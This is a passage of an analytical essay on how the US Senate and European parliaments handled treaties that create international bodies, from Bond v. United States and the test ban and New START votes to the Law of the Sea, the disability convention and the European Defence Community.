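The 1998 law also made it a crime for individuals to possess or use chemical weapons, which revived the old dispute over whether treaties let Congress take power from the states. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her best friend pregnant. In 2006 and 2007 she repeatedly spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend suffered only a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons law, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

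Bond argued that Congress had no power to punish a local assault, even to carry out a treaty. In June 2014 all nine justices of the Supreme Court voted to overturn her conviction but disagreed about the reason. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, held that the law did not cover her conduct. He reasoned that states traditionally handle local crime, and that the Court would not read a law as intruding on that role unless Congress had clearly said so.

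This let the majority avoid deciding whether *Missouri v. Holland* was right. Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito would have decided the constitutional question in Bond's favour. Scalia argued that a treaty cannot give Congress powers it otherwise lacks, which is close to what Senator Bricker had wanted to write into the Constitution.

The decision did not affect the OPCW's inspections. They would probably survive even if the Court later adopted Scalia's view, because Congress can regulate chemical companies under its ordinary power over interstate and foreign commerce. Laws that reach private individuals acting locally are more vulnerable to legal challenge, and after *Bond* drafters need to state explicitly what such laws cover.

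### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining it. In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 President George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft, telling the other negotiators that no rewording could make it acceptable, and the Senate never considered it.

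The administration argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of American companies and of military research on defences against germ weapons. Biology does present inspectors with a harder task than chemistry does:

| | Chemical inspections | Proposed biological inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity a military programme needs | Usually tonnes of agent | A small culture that can multiply within days |
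| What a sample may reveal | The compounds at a plant | A living organism that a competitor could copy |
| Government secrets at risk | Few, since the country was destroying its weapons | Active research on defences |
| Industry's position | Supported ratification | American drug companies opposed routine visits |
| Trade penalty for staying out | Yes | None comparable |

Unreliable inspection alone does not explain why the United States rejected the biological protocol. In 1997 senators approved the chemical convention although both sides expected its inspectors to miss some violations. European governments defended the protocol on similar grounds, arguing that visits would make cheating harder and riskier even if they did not always expose it. But the protocol would have put American drug companies' valuable organisms at risk without protecting any exports, so no influential industry pressed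 the administration to accept imperfect inspections. Bush's officials were also more sceptical of multilateral arms control than Clinton's had been.

Some of the protocol's weakness came from attempts to satisfy the United States. Clinton's negotiators had pressed for limits on visits and on what governments would have to declare about defensive research. These limits protected American laboratories, but they would have protected a foreign weapons programme equally well. They also made it easier for the next administration to dismiss the protocol as ineffective.

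## The nuclear test ban and New START in the Senate

In October 1999, thirty months after it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. At both votes, Republicans held 55 seats, Trent Lott was majority leader and Jesse Helms chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. In December 2010 the Senate approved New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, by 71 votes to 26.

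### What the test ban would have required

Article I of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) bars members from carrying out any nuclear explosion and requires them to prevent one anywhere under their control. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, so the new treaty would mainly have ended underground testing. The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992.

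A new organisation in Vienna would watch for explosions through 321 monitoring stations around the world. Some record ground vibrations, others detect sound waves in the oceans or the air, and others sample the air for radioactive material. This routine monitoring requires no visits to companies or military bases.

A member that suspected a secret test could request an on-site inspection, based on data from the network or from its own satellites and sensors. The organisation's Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 of its 51 elected members would have to vote in favour. Inspectors would arrive within six days of the request and could stay for 60 days, or up to 130 with the council's permission. They would need a separate vote before drilling for radioactive samples.

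Chemical weapons inspections can go ahead unless three-quarters of the inspectors' council votes to stop them. Some governments wanted a similar rule for the test ban, while others wanted each inspection to require a vote in favour. *Article IV – Verification*, an American analysis of the treaty's text, describes the 30-vote rule as the compromise that allowed negotiators to finish. The rule protects members from flimsy accusations, but a country that cheated could escape inspection if 22 council members voted no or abstained.

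The treaty answered several other sovereignty objections. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, it let an inspected country protect unrelated secrets and respect its constitutional limits on searches, and it let a single negative vote block an amendment. A member could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The treaty also cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The United States therefore could not have been bound while any of them stayed out, but each of the 44 could block the treaty by not ratifying it.

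### Two years of delay and twelve days' notice

Clinton sent the test ban treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Helms refused to hold hearings until Clinton also submitted the Kyoto climate protocol and changes to a missile defence treaty with Russia, both of which Helms expected to defeat. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, by the pro-treaty campaigner Daryl Kimball, also faults the White House, which appointed nobody to coordinate support and was then distracted by Clinton's impeachment and the war in Kosovo.

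In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators demanded hearings on the test ban treaty. Senator Byron Dorgan threatened to hold up the Senate's routine business until it took up the treaty. The Republican Jon Kyl was quietly collecting votes against it, and by his own account he had the 34 he needed to block it by 14 September. By the end of the month he had 42. The Democrats did not know this, and Lott surprised them by offering a vote within a week.

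Senate Democrats refused the first timetable for a vote on the test ban treaty, then accepted a slightly longer one on 1 October, with a vote possible from 12 October. The White House had advised against the deal because it thought it needed far longer to negotiate with Republicans. But Democrats had demanded a vote so loudly that they would have looked foolish turning one down, and many thought the treaty would at least win a majority and give them an issue for the 2000 election.

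The agreement allowed Democrats only one amendment, which left the administration almost no room to negotiate conditions with sceptical senators, as it had done to save the chemical weapons treaty. The Foreign Relations Committee held one day of hearings and the Armed Services Committee three. Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican who specialised in arms control, complained that many senators knew little about the test ban treaty.

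### Warheads and small explosions

Opponents of the test ban mainly objected that the United States could not be sure its warheads would keep working if it could never test one. The government was spending $4.5 billion a year on a programme to maintain them with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The directors of the three weapons laboratories testified that the programme was unfinished and that they could not guarantee its success. The next day they wrote that they were confident the programme would work if Congress fully supported it, and that the president could withdraw from the treaty if it failed.

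Lott argued that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to deal with problems. Kimball countered with the laboratories' own study, in which nuclear tests had uncovered fewer than 1 per cent of some 830 defects. This is strong evidence that engineers can find defects without nuclear tests, but it doesn't settle whether they can confirm every repair without them. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, told senators that the laboratories could avoid this problem by rebuilding worn parts to their original, tested specifications.

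Senators also doubted that the network could catch small tests. Paul Robinson, director of the Sandia laboratory, said explosions below one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) could help with certain weapon designs and that monitors would probably never identify them all. Kimball accepted that the smallest explosions might escape detection, but argued that tests below a few hundred tons reveal too little about a modern thermonuclear weapon to matter. The two sides therefore disagreed about how much a country could gain by cheating, which is hard for senators to judge after four days of hearings.

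The United States was already forgoing nuclear tests without a treaty. International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999) found that even after most Republican senators had voted against the test ban treaty, there was a consensus among them that the country should continue its moratorium. They mainly wanted to keep the freedom to end it. Article IX preserved some of that freedom by allowing withdrawal, but leaving a treaty is politically harder than changing a policy. Clinton's negotiators had earlier sought an easier exit after ten years but gave it up under pressure from other governments. The Senate could not restore the easier exit with a reservation, because the treaty forbids reservations to its articles.

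Conservative activists attacked the treaty as a threat to American sovereignty, but senators argued mostly about the ban itself and whether rivals would obey it. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how senators regard international inspectors.

### The attempt to postpone the vote

Within days of accepting the timetable, Democrats learned that they would lose the vote. Sixty-two senators, including 24 Republicans, signed a letter asking to postpone it until the next Congress. Clinton also asked for a delay, but Helms wanted a written promise that Clinton would not seek another vote while he was president. Clinton refused, because he did not want to tell other governments that the United States had given up on the treaty for the rest of his term.

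Changing the timetable required every senator's consent, and Helms, Kyl and three others told Lott they would object. Five Republicans could still have stopped Lott by joining the Democrats, because he needed a simple majority to bring the treaty back to the floor. Every Republican voted with him, including the letter's signatories and four senators who supported the treaty. John Warner, who had helped organise the letter, explained that Republicans should never have to challenge their leader.

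The Senate voted 51 to 48 against the nuclear test ban treaty, with the Democrat Robert Byrd answering "present" (Congressional Record, *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote*, 1999). The treaty fell 18 votes short of two-thirds of those voting.

### Substance, party and preparation

Lott said afterwards that the vote was purely about the treaty's substance, while Clinton blamed politics. The failed attempt to postpone the vote is the clearest evidence of partisanship, since senators who thought an immediate vote was a mistake still voted to hold one. Lott had his own reasons to stand firm, as conservatives had attacked him for supporting the chemical weapons treaty and he had told Democrats he would not go through that again.

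Partisanship does not explain every vote on the test ban. The Ashbrook Center's *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control* argues that Lugar, Olympia Snowe and other moderates who voted no did so on the merits. Lugar had usually supported arms control, so his opposition is good evidence that the treaty's content mattered, even though he also objected to the rushed debate. A commentary published by the Acronym Institute estimates that only a dozen or so Republicans opposed all treaty limits on American weapons. The others might have accepted a different treaty, but not necessarily this one.

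Better preparation could probably have prevented the defeat, because Democrats would have had good reason to refuse Lott's offer if they had known about Kyl's count. Winning approval would have been much harder. Even with all 45 Democrats voting yes, the treaty would have needed 22 Republicans, and only four supported it. Nearly all of the 24 Republicans who signed the letter would have had to vote yes, although some of them opposed the treaty and only wanted to spare the country an embarrassing rejection.

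### New START

Presidents Barack Obama of the United States and Dmitry Medvedev of Russia signed New START in April 2010. Each country could deploy at most 1,550 nuclear warheads on at most 700 missiles and bombers. Each could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, and the treaty created no independent agency. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. A joint commission handled disputes, but it needed both governments' agreement to decide anything, so other countries could not send inspectors to an American base.

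Obama sent New START to the Senate in May. The Foreign Relations Committee held about a dozen hearings before approving it by 14 votes to 4 in September. Lugar led the Republican supporters. Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, backed the treaty, as did six Republican former secretaries of state. Military leaders had also supported Clinton's test ban, so their backing alone cannot explain the different result. Former Republican officials had been more hostile in 1999, when six former defence secretaries warned against a permanent end to testing and Henry Kissinger, who later supported New START, opposed approval on the day of the vote.

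Kyl had again organised the sceptics, and he wanted more money for ageing nuclear laboratories and factories. The administration eventually promised about $85 billion over ten years. This was a side payment, something of value that a president offers outside a treaty's terms to win votes for it. Lamar Alexander of Tennessee, which has one of the factories, cited the money when he announced his support. The promise probably helped with some hesitant Republicans, but Kyl, who had bargained hardest for it, still voted no.

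Side payments of this kind work best when they address the objection. Senators worried that a smaller arsenal would also be less reliable, and the money was meant to keep it reliable. Clinton's reorganisation of the foreign affairs agencies may have helped bring the chemical weapons treaty to a vote, but it gave other senators no new reason to think the treaty was safe.

Republicans also feared that the treaty's preamble, which linked offensive weapons to missile defences, would restrict American defences. John McCain proposed deleting the passage. The Senate rejected his proposal by 59 votes to 37 because changing the text would have meant reopening negotiations with Russia. Instead, it attached an understanding on missile defence to its consent.

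Thirteen Republicans voted for New START on 22 December. Seven of them, including Lugar, Snowe and Susan Collins, had voted against the test ban in 1999, according to the Congressional Record. Their votes depended on the treaty and the circumstances, not on a general opposition to arms control.

| | Test ban, 1999 | New START, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the Senate | Two years, nearly all without hearings | Seven months |
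| Hearings | Four days, shortly before the vote | About a dozen in one committee |
| Republican votes needed if every Democrat voted yes | 22 | 7 |
| Republican votes won | 4 | 13 |
| Duration | Unlimited | Ten years, with one extension of up to five |
| Who could order an inspection | An international council | The other party, within an annual limit |
| Main limit on the United States | No nuclear explosions | Fewer deployed weapons, with modernisation allowed |

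Careful handling only partly explains this result. New START needed far fewer Republican votes than the test ban, and the thirteen it received would not have been enough to ratify the test ban in 1999. It also renewed a kind of agreement that senators had known since the Cold War, and it restored American inspections in Russia, which had stopped when an earlier treaty expired in December 2009.

New START's supporters timed their vote better than the test ban's had. They brought the treaty to a vote after the November 2010 elections but before the new Congress began in January, when Democrats would have fewer seats and the treaty would need 14 Republicans if all 100 senators voted. Opponents complained about voting in that interval, but they could not plausibly say that the Senate had lacked time to study the treaty.

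### What became of the test ban

Lott and Helms claimed that the 1999 vote released the United States from its duties as a signatory. The Clinton administration disagreed and kept the moratorium on nuclear testing. The treaty returned to the Foreign Relations Committee, and the Senate has not voted on it since.

Russia ratified the test ban in 2000, but in November 2023 President Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing the ratification, a step he presented as matching the American position. Russia remained a signatory and said it would keep its monitoring stations running. The withdrawal left the treaty without nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to take effect, including those of the United States and China. The monitoring network operates anyway, but no government can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

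In February 2026 the American official Thomas DiNanno accused China of carrying out nuclear test explosions and muffling them to avoid detection, according to The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. If true, the accusation supports the senators who doubted in 1999 that monitors would catch small tests. But the United States had no right to send inspectors, partly because it had never ratified the test ban treaty. Trump had already announced plans to test "on an equal basis" with China and Russia, though it was unclear what he meant.

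Russia's withdrawal shows that a rival can change its mind decades after ratifying, and that a country that stays out can give its rivals an excuse to leave. American ratification might not have kept Russia in during the war in Ukraine, but it would have removed Putin's stated reason for leaving.

### What became of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its text allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021 (DiNanno, *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State for Arms Control*, 2026). Inspections had ended in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026).

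Opponents who say that rivals may not stay bound are right about the inspections. The United States had a legal right to inspect Russian bases but could not use it in practice once Russia refused. Russia did promise to keep to the limits, and Washington never accused it of exceeding them, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, added that American intelligence can judge independently whether Russia is keeping its promises. The loss of inspections was therefore less dangerous than it would be under a treaty that depended on inspectors alone.

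China was never bound by New START. Arab News' *US says new nuclear deal should include China* reports DiNanno's charge that Beijing exploited American and Russian restraint to expand its arsenal, and that it was on track for more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. A treaty between two countries does have a real weakness when a third is catching up. But a Chinese total of around 1,000 would still be below the 1,550 warheads that New START let the United States deploy, so the complaint does not show that the treaty left the United States behind.

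Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, but Trump did not accept and called for a better treaty. Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that his administration also wants to cover Russia's tactical nuclear weapons, which New START left out. China has refused to join, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. An agreement that included China would better address the objection about rivals, but while the United States waits for one, Russia's long-range weapons are under no agreed limit.

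On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. Their declaration set no limits on weapons. The council suggests that all three might eventually voluntarily observe New START's old ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, since China is unlikely to exceed it. A voluntary ceiling would not need the Senate's approval, but it would not give them the right to inspect each other.

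## The Law of the Sea and disability conventions in the Senate

By July 2012, 34 Republican senators had publicly opposed the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, enough to block it if all 100 senators voted. That December, the Senate rejected the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Opponents called both treaties a threat to American sovereignty. The Law of the Sea convention has an international body that licenses mining and receives payments, while the disability convention has only a committee that gives advice.

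### The International Seabed Authority

The Law of the Sea Convention gives a coastal state sovereignty over the sea up to 12 nautical miles from its shore, and rights to resources up to 200 nautical miles out. The state's rights over the seabed can reach further if its continental shelf does. No state owns the minerals beyond these limits. They are administered by the International Seabed Authority in Kingston, Jamaica, which had fewer than 40 employees in 2007.

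A company that wants to mine there under the convention needs a member state to sponsor it and a contract with the Authority. The company pays the Authority, which is meant to share the proceeds among countries, with particular regard to poorer ones. Under Article 82, the Authority also receives payments for oil, gas and minerals that a coastal state extracts from its continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles. These payments start in the sixth year of production at 1 per cent of the value of production and reach 7 per cent in the twelfth.

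President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the Law of the Sea convention in 1982. He later said that it fairly balanced the interests of all states except in its rules on seabed mining, and he told the government to follow its rules on traditional uses of the sea, such as navigation. Britain and other industrial countries shared his concerns about mining, and in 1994 governments concluded a second agreement that rewrote the mining rules.

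| American objection in 1982 | What the 1994 agreement provided |
|---|---|
| Mining companies would have to hand over technology | No compulsory transfer |
| The Authority could limit how much companies mined | No production limits of this kind |
| The United States would have too little say | A permanent American seat on the Authority's Council, which takes its most important decisions by consensus |
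| Other members could change the mining rules and bind the United States | No amendment to the mining rules without American approval |

Supporters and opponents disagreed about whether the changes would have satisfied Reagan. Casey (2007), a State Department spokesman, said in *Law Of The Sea Convention* that they overcame all of Reagan's objections. Opponents cited a diary entry from June 1982 in which Reagan decided not to sign "even without seabed mining provisions". The entry is good evidence that he disliked more than the mining rules, but it doesn't identify any other provision that would harm the United States.

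The Council seat would let the United States block new mining regulations and any formula for sharing revenue, though it could not block another country's mining contract by itself. The president's representative would hold the seat. If that official let an amendment to the mining rules through and three-quarters of members then ratified it, the amendment could bind the United States without the Senate's consent. Borah had raised a similar worry about the League of Nations. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee responded to the amendment risk with a condition requiring the president to submit all but technical amendments to the Senate.

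### Two committee votes and 34 opponents

President Clinton sent the convention and the 1994 agreement to the Senate in October 1994. The Foreign Relations Committee first approved them in February 2004, by 19 votes to 0, but the full Senate took no action. President George W. Bush urged approval again in May 2007. That October the committee voted 17 to 4 in favour, with six Republicans voting yes and four voting no, according to the committee's *Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2007).

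The Washington Times (2007) reported that Republican leaders immediately began collecting signatures from 34 senators, hoping to persuade Bush and the Democrats to put off a floor vote. The Senate did not vote that year or the next.

In July 2012, after John Kerry, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had revived the Law of the Sea convention, the number of senators opposed to it reached 34. The Arms Control Association's *Is All Hope LOST for the Law of the Sea Treaty?* reports that 31 senators signed a letter to Majority Leader Harry Reid, and that Johnny Isakson, Rob Portman and Kelly Ayotte added their opposition in separate letters on 16 July.

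Wong and Lengell (2012) report in *DeMint* that the treaty's main Senate supporter said there was still time to win votes before a ballot planned for late in the year. That vote never took place. Reid had little reason to devote days of debate to a treaty that would probably lose, and a formal defeat might have made it harder to revive, as had happened with the test ban. The public count in 2012 kept supporters from repeating the Democrats' mistake of 1999, but it stopped the treaty as effectively as a formal defeat would have.

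A letter is weaker evidence of a senator's views than a vote. Senators can sign one before a full debate, and before anyone has offered them conditions in return for support. Some of the 34 signers might have changed their minds, as Dole did over chemical weapons. But the chemical weapons treaty had a start date and trade penalties that gave both sides a reason to bargain. The Law of the Sea Convention had been in force since 1994, and the United States was already using its navigation rules without having joined, so delay seemed to do little harm.

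### The Navy and industry against the sovereignty case

The Joint Chiefs of Staff and every living Chief of Naval Operations (the Navy's most senior officer) wrote to the committee in support of the Law of the Sea Convention. The Navy wanted secure legal rights to pass through foreign straits and coastal zones. The Chamber of Commerce, the American Petroleum Institute and several telecommunications companies also backed the convention.

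Oil companies wanted other countries to recognise American rights over the continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles. Paul Kelly, who testified for the industry, put this area at more than 291,000 square miles. Supporters could therefore argue that joining the Law of the Sea Convention would extend American sovereign rights. The United States announced the limits of this shelf on its own in December 2023, without the review by the convention's expert commission that makes a member's limits final and binding.

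Opponents replied that the Navy was managing well without the treaty, according to The Washington Times (2012). This was a reasonable reply, since most countries accept the navigation rules as customary law. But customary law can shift as governments change their behaviour, and a country outside the convention cannot vote on amendments to it.

Senators Jim DeMint and David Vitter set out the sovereignty case in minority views attached to the 2007 committee report, where they called the Authority an international organisation with taxing power. This was their best objection to the Authority itself, because the 1994 agreement left the Article 82 payments in place and the convention does not allow a reservation against them. Yet the oil industry, whose production would generate the payments, supported the treaty, presumably because secure rights were worth more to it than the share it would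 lose.

DeMint and Vitter also feared that foreign judges would rule on American military operations. The convention lets members exclude disputes about military activities, and the committee's resolution added that each state alone decides which of its activities are military, much as Connally had done for domestic matters in 1946. The two senators pointed out that the treaty doesn't give states that right, so a tribunal might decide for itself. A 2019 case gives them some support. Russia had excluded military disputes, though without claiming the sole right to define them, and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea provisionally rejected its argument that a clash in which it seized three Ukrainian naval vessels was a military matter.

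The senators also objected that submarines would have to surface in foreign territorial waters. This objection was much weaker, because the United States had already agreed in a 1958 convention that submarines claiming a right of passage must surface.

The 2012 letter went further than these specific objections. Its signatories feared that American sovereignty "could be subjugated in many areas to a supranational government", according to TheBlaze's *No Backdoor Kyoto Protocol This Year* (2012). This fear greatly exaggerates the powers of the Authority, which deals with seabed minerals and has no control over American ships.

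### Mining without the Authority

The United States is preparing to let companies mine the international seabed under American law. A 1980 act, which Congress passed while governments were still negotiating the convention, allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license American citizens and companies. In April 2025 President Trump ordered faster reviews, and in January 2026 NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) began allowing companies to apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together.

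The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed. Part of this area overlaps with areas that its sister companies in Nauru and Tonga hold Authority contracts to explore, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the company expected NOAA to decide by mid-December 2026 whether to certify the application. An environmental review would still have to follow. The exploration leases that the government awarded in November (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026) cover American federal waters, where the Authority has no role.

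Opponents of the convention can reasonably say that staying out preserved this freedom. Non-members have no treaty duty to ask the Authority for permission, although critics argue that its exclusive control has become customary law. But the United States has had no vote in more than a decade of talks on mining regulations, which the Authority had still not adopted by early 2026, according to Mondaq's *NOAA Finalizes Changes To Deep Seabed Mining Regulations*. Companies with American permits may also face legal trouble in countries that recognise only the Authority's contracts.

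### A committee that can only recommend

The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2006, requires members to ban discrimination and improve access to education, work and public services. Its oversight body, a committee of 18 experts, reviews reports from governments and publishes recommendations, but it cannot impose penalties or order a government to change its laws. A separate protocol lets individuals complain to the committee, but President Obama did not ask the Senate to approve it.

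The United States already had strong disability laws, including the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. In *Senate Treaty Document 112-7*, Obama told senators that existing law was enough to implement the convention. Supporters mainly expected benefits abroad. They argued that ratification would let the United States more credibly press other countries to adopt similar standards, which would help disabled Americans, including veterans, who travel or work there.

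Groups representing homeschooling parents led much of the opposition to the disability convention. Article 7 makes the best interests of the child "a primary consideration" in decisions about disabled children. Opponents feared officials would use this phrase to overrule parents, for example by sending a disabled child to school against the family's wishes. They also feared Congress could use the treaty to legislate on education and family life, which the states mostly control. *Missouri v. Holland* gave this second fear some legal basis, but Congress would still have had to pass such a law.

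The Foreign Relations Committee recommended three reservations, eight understandings and two declarations, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 112-6* (2012). Several answered these fears directly:

- A reservation protected the division of powers between the federal government and the states.
- One understanding gave "best interests of the child" the same meaning as in American law.
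- Another stated that the experts could not compel the United States to act and that their conclusions were not binding.
- A declaration prevented American courts from enforcing the convention directly.

Opponents had some reason to doubt that these terms would hold. In 1994 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a different treaty, claimed that it could judge whether a state's reservation was valid. If the reservation was invalid, the committee said, the state would normally be bound by the treaty as if it had never made the reservation. The United States rejected these claims, and no UN committee could have forced it to comply.

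The reservations also weakened the argument for joining. If the convention wouldn't change American law, its benefits at home were small, and a senator who saw even a slight risk to parents could decide it wasn't worth taking. Supporters said joining would bring influence abroad, but that was harder to prove.

### The vote of December 2012

The timing also hurt the convention. In September, 36 Republican senators had signed a letter opposing a vote on any treaty between the November elections and the start of the new Congress. The Senate had approved New START in that same period after an earlier election. On 27 November, 36 senators voted against taking up the disability convention, according to the Congressional Record's *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2012).

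Bob Dole came to the Senate chamber in a wheelchair on 4 December to support the disability convention. He was 89 and had lived with a serious arm injury since the Second World War. His endorsement had probably helped the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but this time few Republicans followed him. The Senate voted 61 to 38 in favour, five votes short of the required two-thirds. All the Democrats and eight Republicans voted yes, including Ayotte, who had helped block the Law of the Sea Convention five months earlier.

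The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the disability convention again in July 2014, this time with nine understandings, according to its *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2014). The full Senate did not vote on it.

Opponents invoked sovereignty about as strongly against the disability convention's advisory committee as against the Law of the Sea's authority, which can license mines and collect money. A body's formal powers therefore did not determine how strongly senators raised the objection. Ayotte and a few others may still have supported the disability convention partly because its committee could only advise. The evidence is limited because both campaigns took place in the same Senate in an election year and involved many of the same senators.

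### How advice can gain force

Opponents' best argument was that courts and later practice can give recommendations legal weight after a country has joined. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the Supreme Court abolished the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18. The majority noted that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has never ratified, forbids such executions. It also cited a human rights treaty that the United States had joined with a reservation on this point.

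This case shows that a treaty can influence American judges in a way the Senate tried to prevent, although the majority used the treaties only to confirm a conclusion it had reached on other grounds. It also suggests that refusing to ratify offers limited protection, because the United States had not joined one of the treaties the Court cited. But international decisions can have little direct force in American courts. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court held that American courts did not have to enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice because Congress had not passed a law to give it effect, even though the judgment bound the United States under international law.

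The disability committee's practice further supports opponents. In 2014 it concluded that members must replace guardianship systems in which someone else makes decisions for a disabled adult. In 2016 it said that running separate special schools alongside ordinary ones was incompatible with the convention. American states use both guardianship and special schools, so the committee would probably have told the United States that its laws did not comply, despite Obama's assurance.

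Many countries that joined the convention have kept both practices, and the committee cannot punish them. Its conclusions would have given American campaigners a new argument for changing state laws, but those laws would have changed only if state legislators or American judges accepted it.

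## The European Defence Community and the International Criminal Court in European parliaments

Legislatures outside the United States have also decided whether to accept international bodies with power over their own governments. In August 1954 the French National Assembly refused to merge most of the French army into a European one. In 1999 the French parliament amended the constitution so that France could join the International Criminal Court, which can try even a sitting French president.

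### A common army under a commissariat

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty creating the European Defence Community on 27 May 1952. The Korean War had convinced the United States that Western Europe needed German soldiers to deter a Soviet attack. In October 1950, the French prime minister, René Pleven, had proposed placing those soldiers in a European army so that West Germany would not have its own.

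Member states would have put most of their forces in Europe into a single army with a common budget and uniform. Each division would have come from one country, and each corps would have combined divisions from several countries. France could have kept separate forces for its overseas territories. The army would have been run by a commissariat of nine people who could not take instructions from their governments. A council of national ministers would have kept control of the most important decisions. Companies would have needed a licence from the commissariat to make weapons or carry out military research, much as MIRI's draft treaty would require AI developers to seek approval for large training runs. The treaty was to last 50 years.

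Parliaments in West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg approved the treaty between March 1953 and April 1954. Italy was ready to follow, according to CVCE (1997), a research archive on European integration. After the opposition challenged the plan in the Constitutional Court, West Germany amended its constitution to state that nothing in it prevented the treaty.

### The vote of 30 August 1954

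Successive French governments held the treaty back for more than two years because their coalitions were divided over it. Pierre Mendès France, who became prime minister in June 1954, also had doubts. At a conference in Brussels that August, he asked the other five governments to make the Community less supranational, for example by letting each member veto the commissariat's decisions for eight years. They refused. Four of them already had their parliaments' approval, and changes on that scale would probably have required them to seek it again.

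Mendès France then put the treaty before the National Assembly but declined to stake his government's survival on it. Supporters expected to lose and moved to adjourn the debate. Opponents replied with a *question préalable*, a motion that rejects a bill without debating its substance. Mendès France persuaded them to withdraw it, but it soon returned to the Assembly, according to CVCE's *Debates in the National Assembly on 30 August 1954*. The rules allowed one speaker for each side to address the motion.

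The Assembly adopted the motion by 319 votes to 264, with Mendès France and his cabinet abstaining. Time's *France the assassination* reports that the former prime minister Paul Reynaud protested from the rostrum that deputies had rejected the treaty without hearing either Pleven, its author, or Robert Schuman, who had signed it. Deputies had argued about the European army for years, so the motion probably did more to spare them a long final debate than to change the result.

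### Four objections behind one result

The purest sovereignty objection concerned the army itself. Édouard Herriot, a former prime minister who spoke for the motion, told deputies that the Community would mean "the end of France", according to Papers Past's *Final Vote*, a press report from the time. *The Domestic and Ideational Sources of the European Defence Community's Defeat* (Gabr, 2014) recounts his argument that an army is not just a sum of conscripts but a country rallying around its flag. No inspection rule or voting procedure could have met this objection, because the treaty's purpose was to merge the armies.

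Other deputies cared more about who would be in the European army. France had fought Germany three times since 1870, and many deputies did not want to see German soldiers again under any flag. The final treaty was also more favourable to West Germany than Pleven's plan had been. German negotiators had secured a defence ministry for their country and a board in place of a single commissioner, who would very probably have been French. The historian Emmanuel Mourlon-Druol notes that the French parliament had never approved these concessions.

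Britain's refusal to join made the German problem worse, since France would have had to balance West Germany inside the Community without British help. The threat that had produced the plan was also fading. Stalin died in March 1953, the fighting in Korea stopped that July, and by 1954 it was harder to argue that France had to accept an unwelcome treaty quickly.

The count does not show how many deputies voted for the motion because of each objection. About 100 of the 319 votes came from Communists and their close allies, who opposed rearming West Germany and tying France to the United States. The motion would have failed without them, so the vote is poor evidence that a majority of deputies rejected supranational control as such.

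Mendès France had told the Assembly that West Germany would have to be rearmed in some way, and in October 1954 the Western governments agreed to admit it to NATO with a national army. Britain promised to keep forces on the continent. The National Assembly narrowly approved these agreements in December, after Mendès France made them a question of confidence. It had now accepted German soldiers under a German government after rejecting them under a European commissariat in August, so fear of Germany cannot fully explain the August vote. But more had changed than the removal of the commissariat. Britain's promise met another objection, and deputies had seen that rejecting one plan would not stop German rearmament.

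### What the International Criminal Court can do

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, transfers much less. A conference in Rome adopted it in July 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The United States, China and Israel voted against it. The court opened in The Hague in July 2002, after 60 states had ratified the statute.

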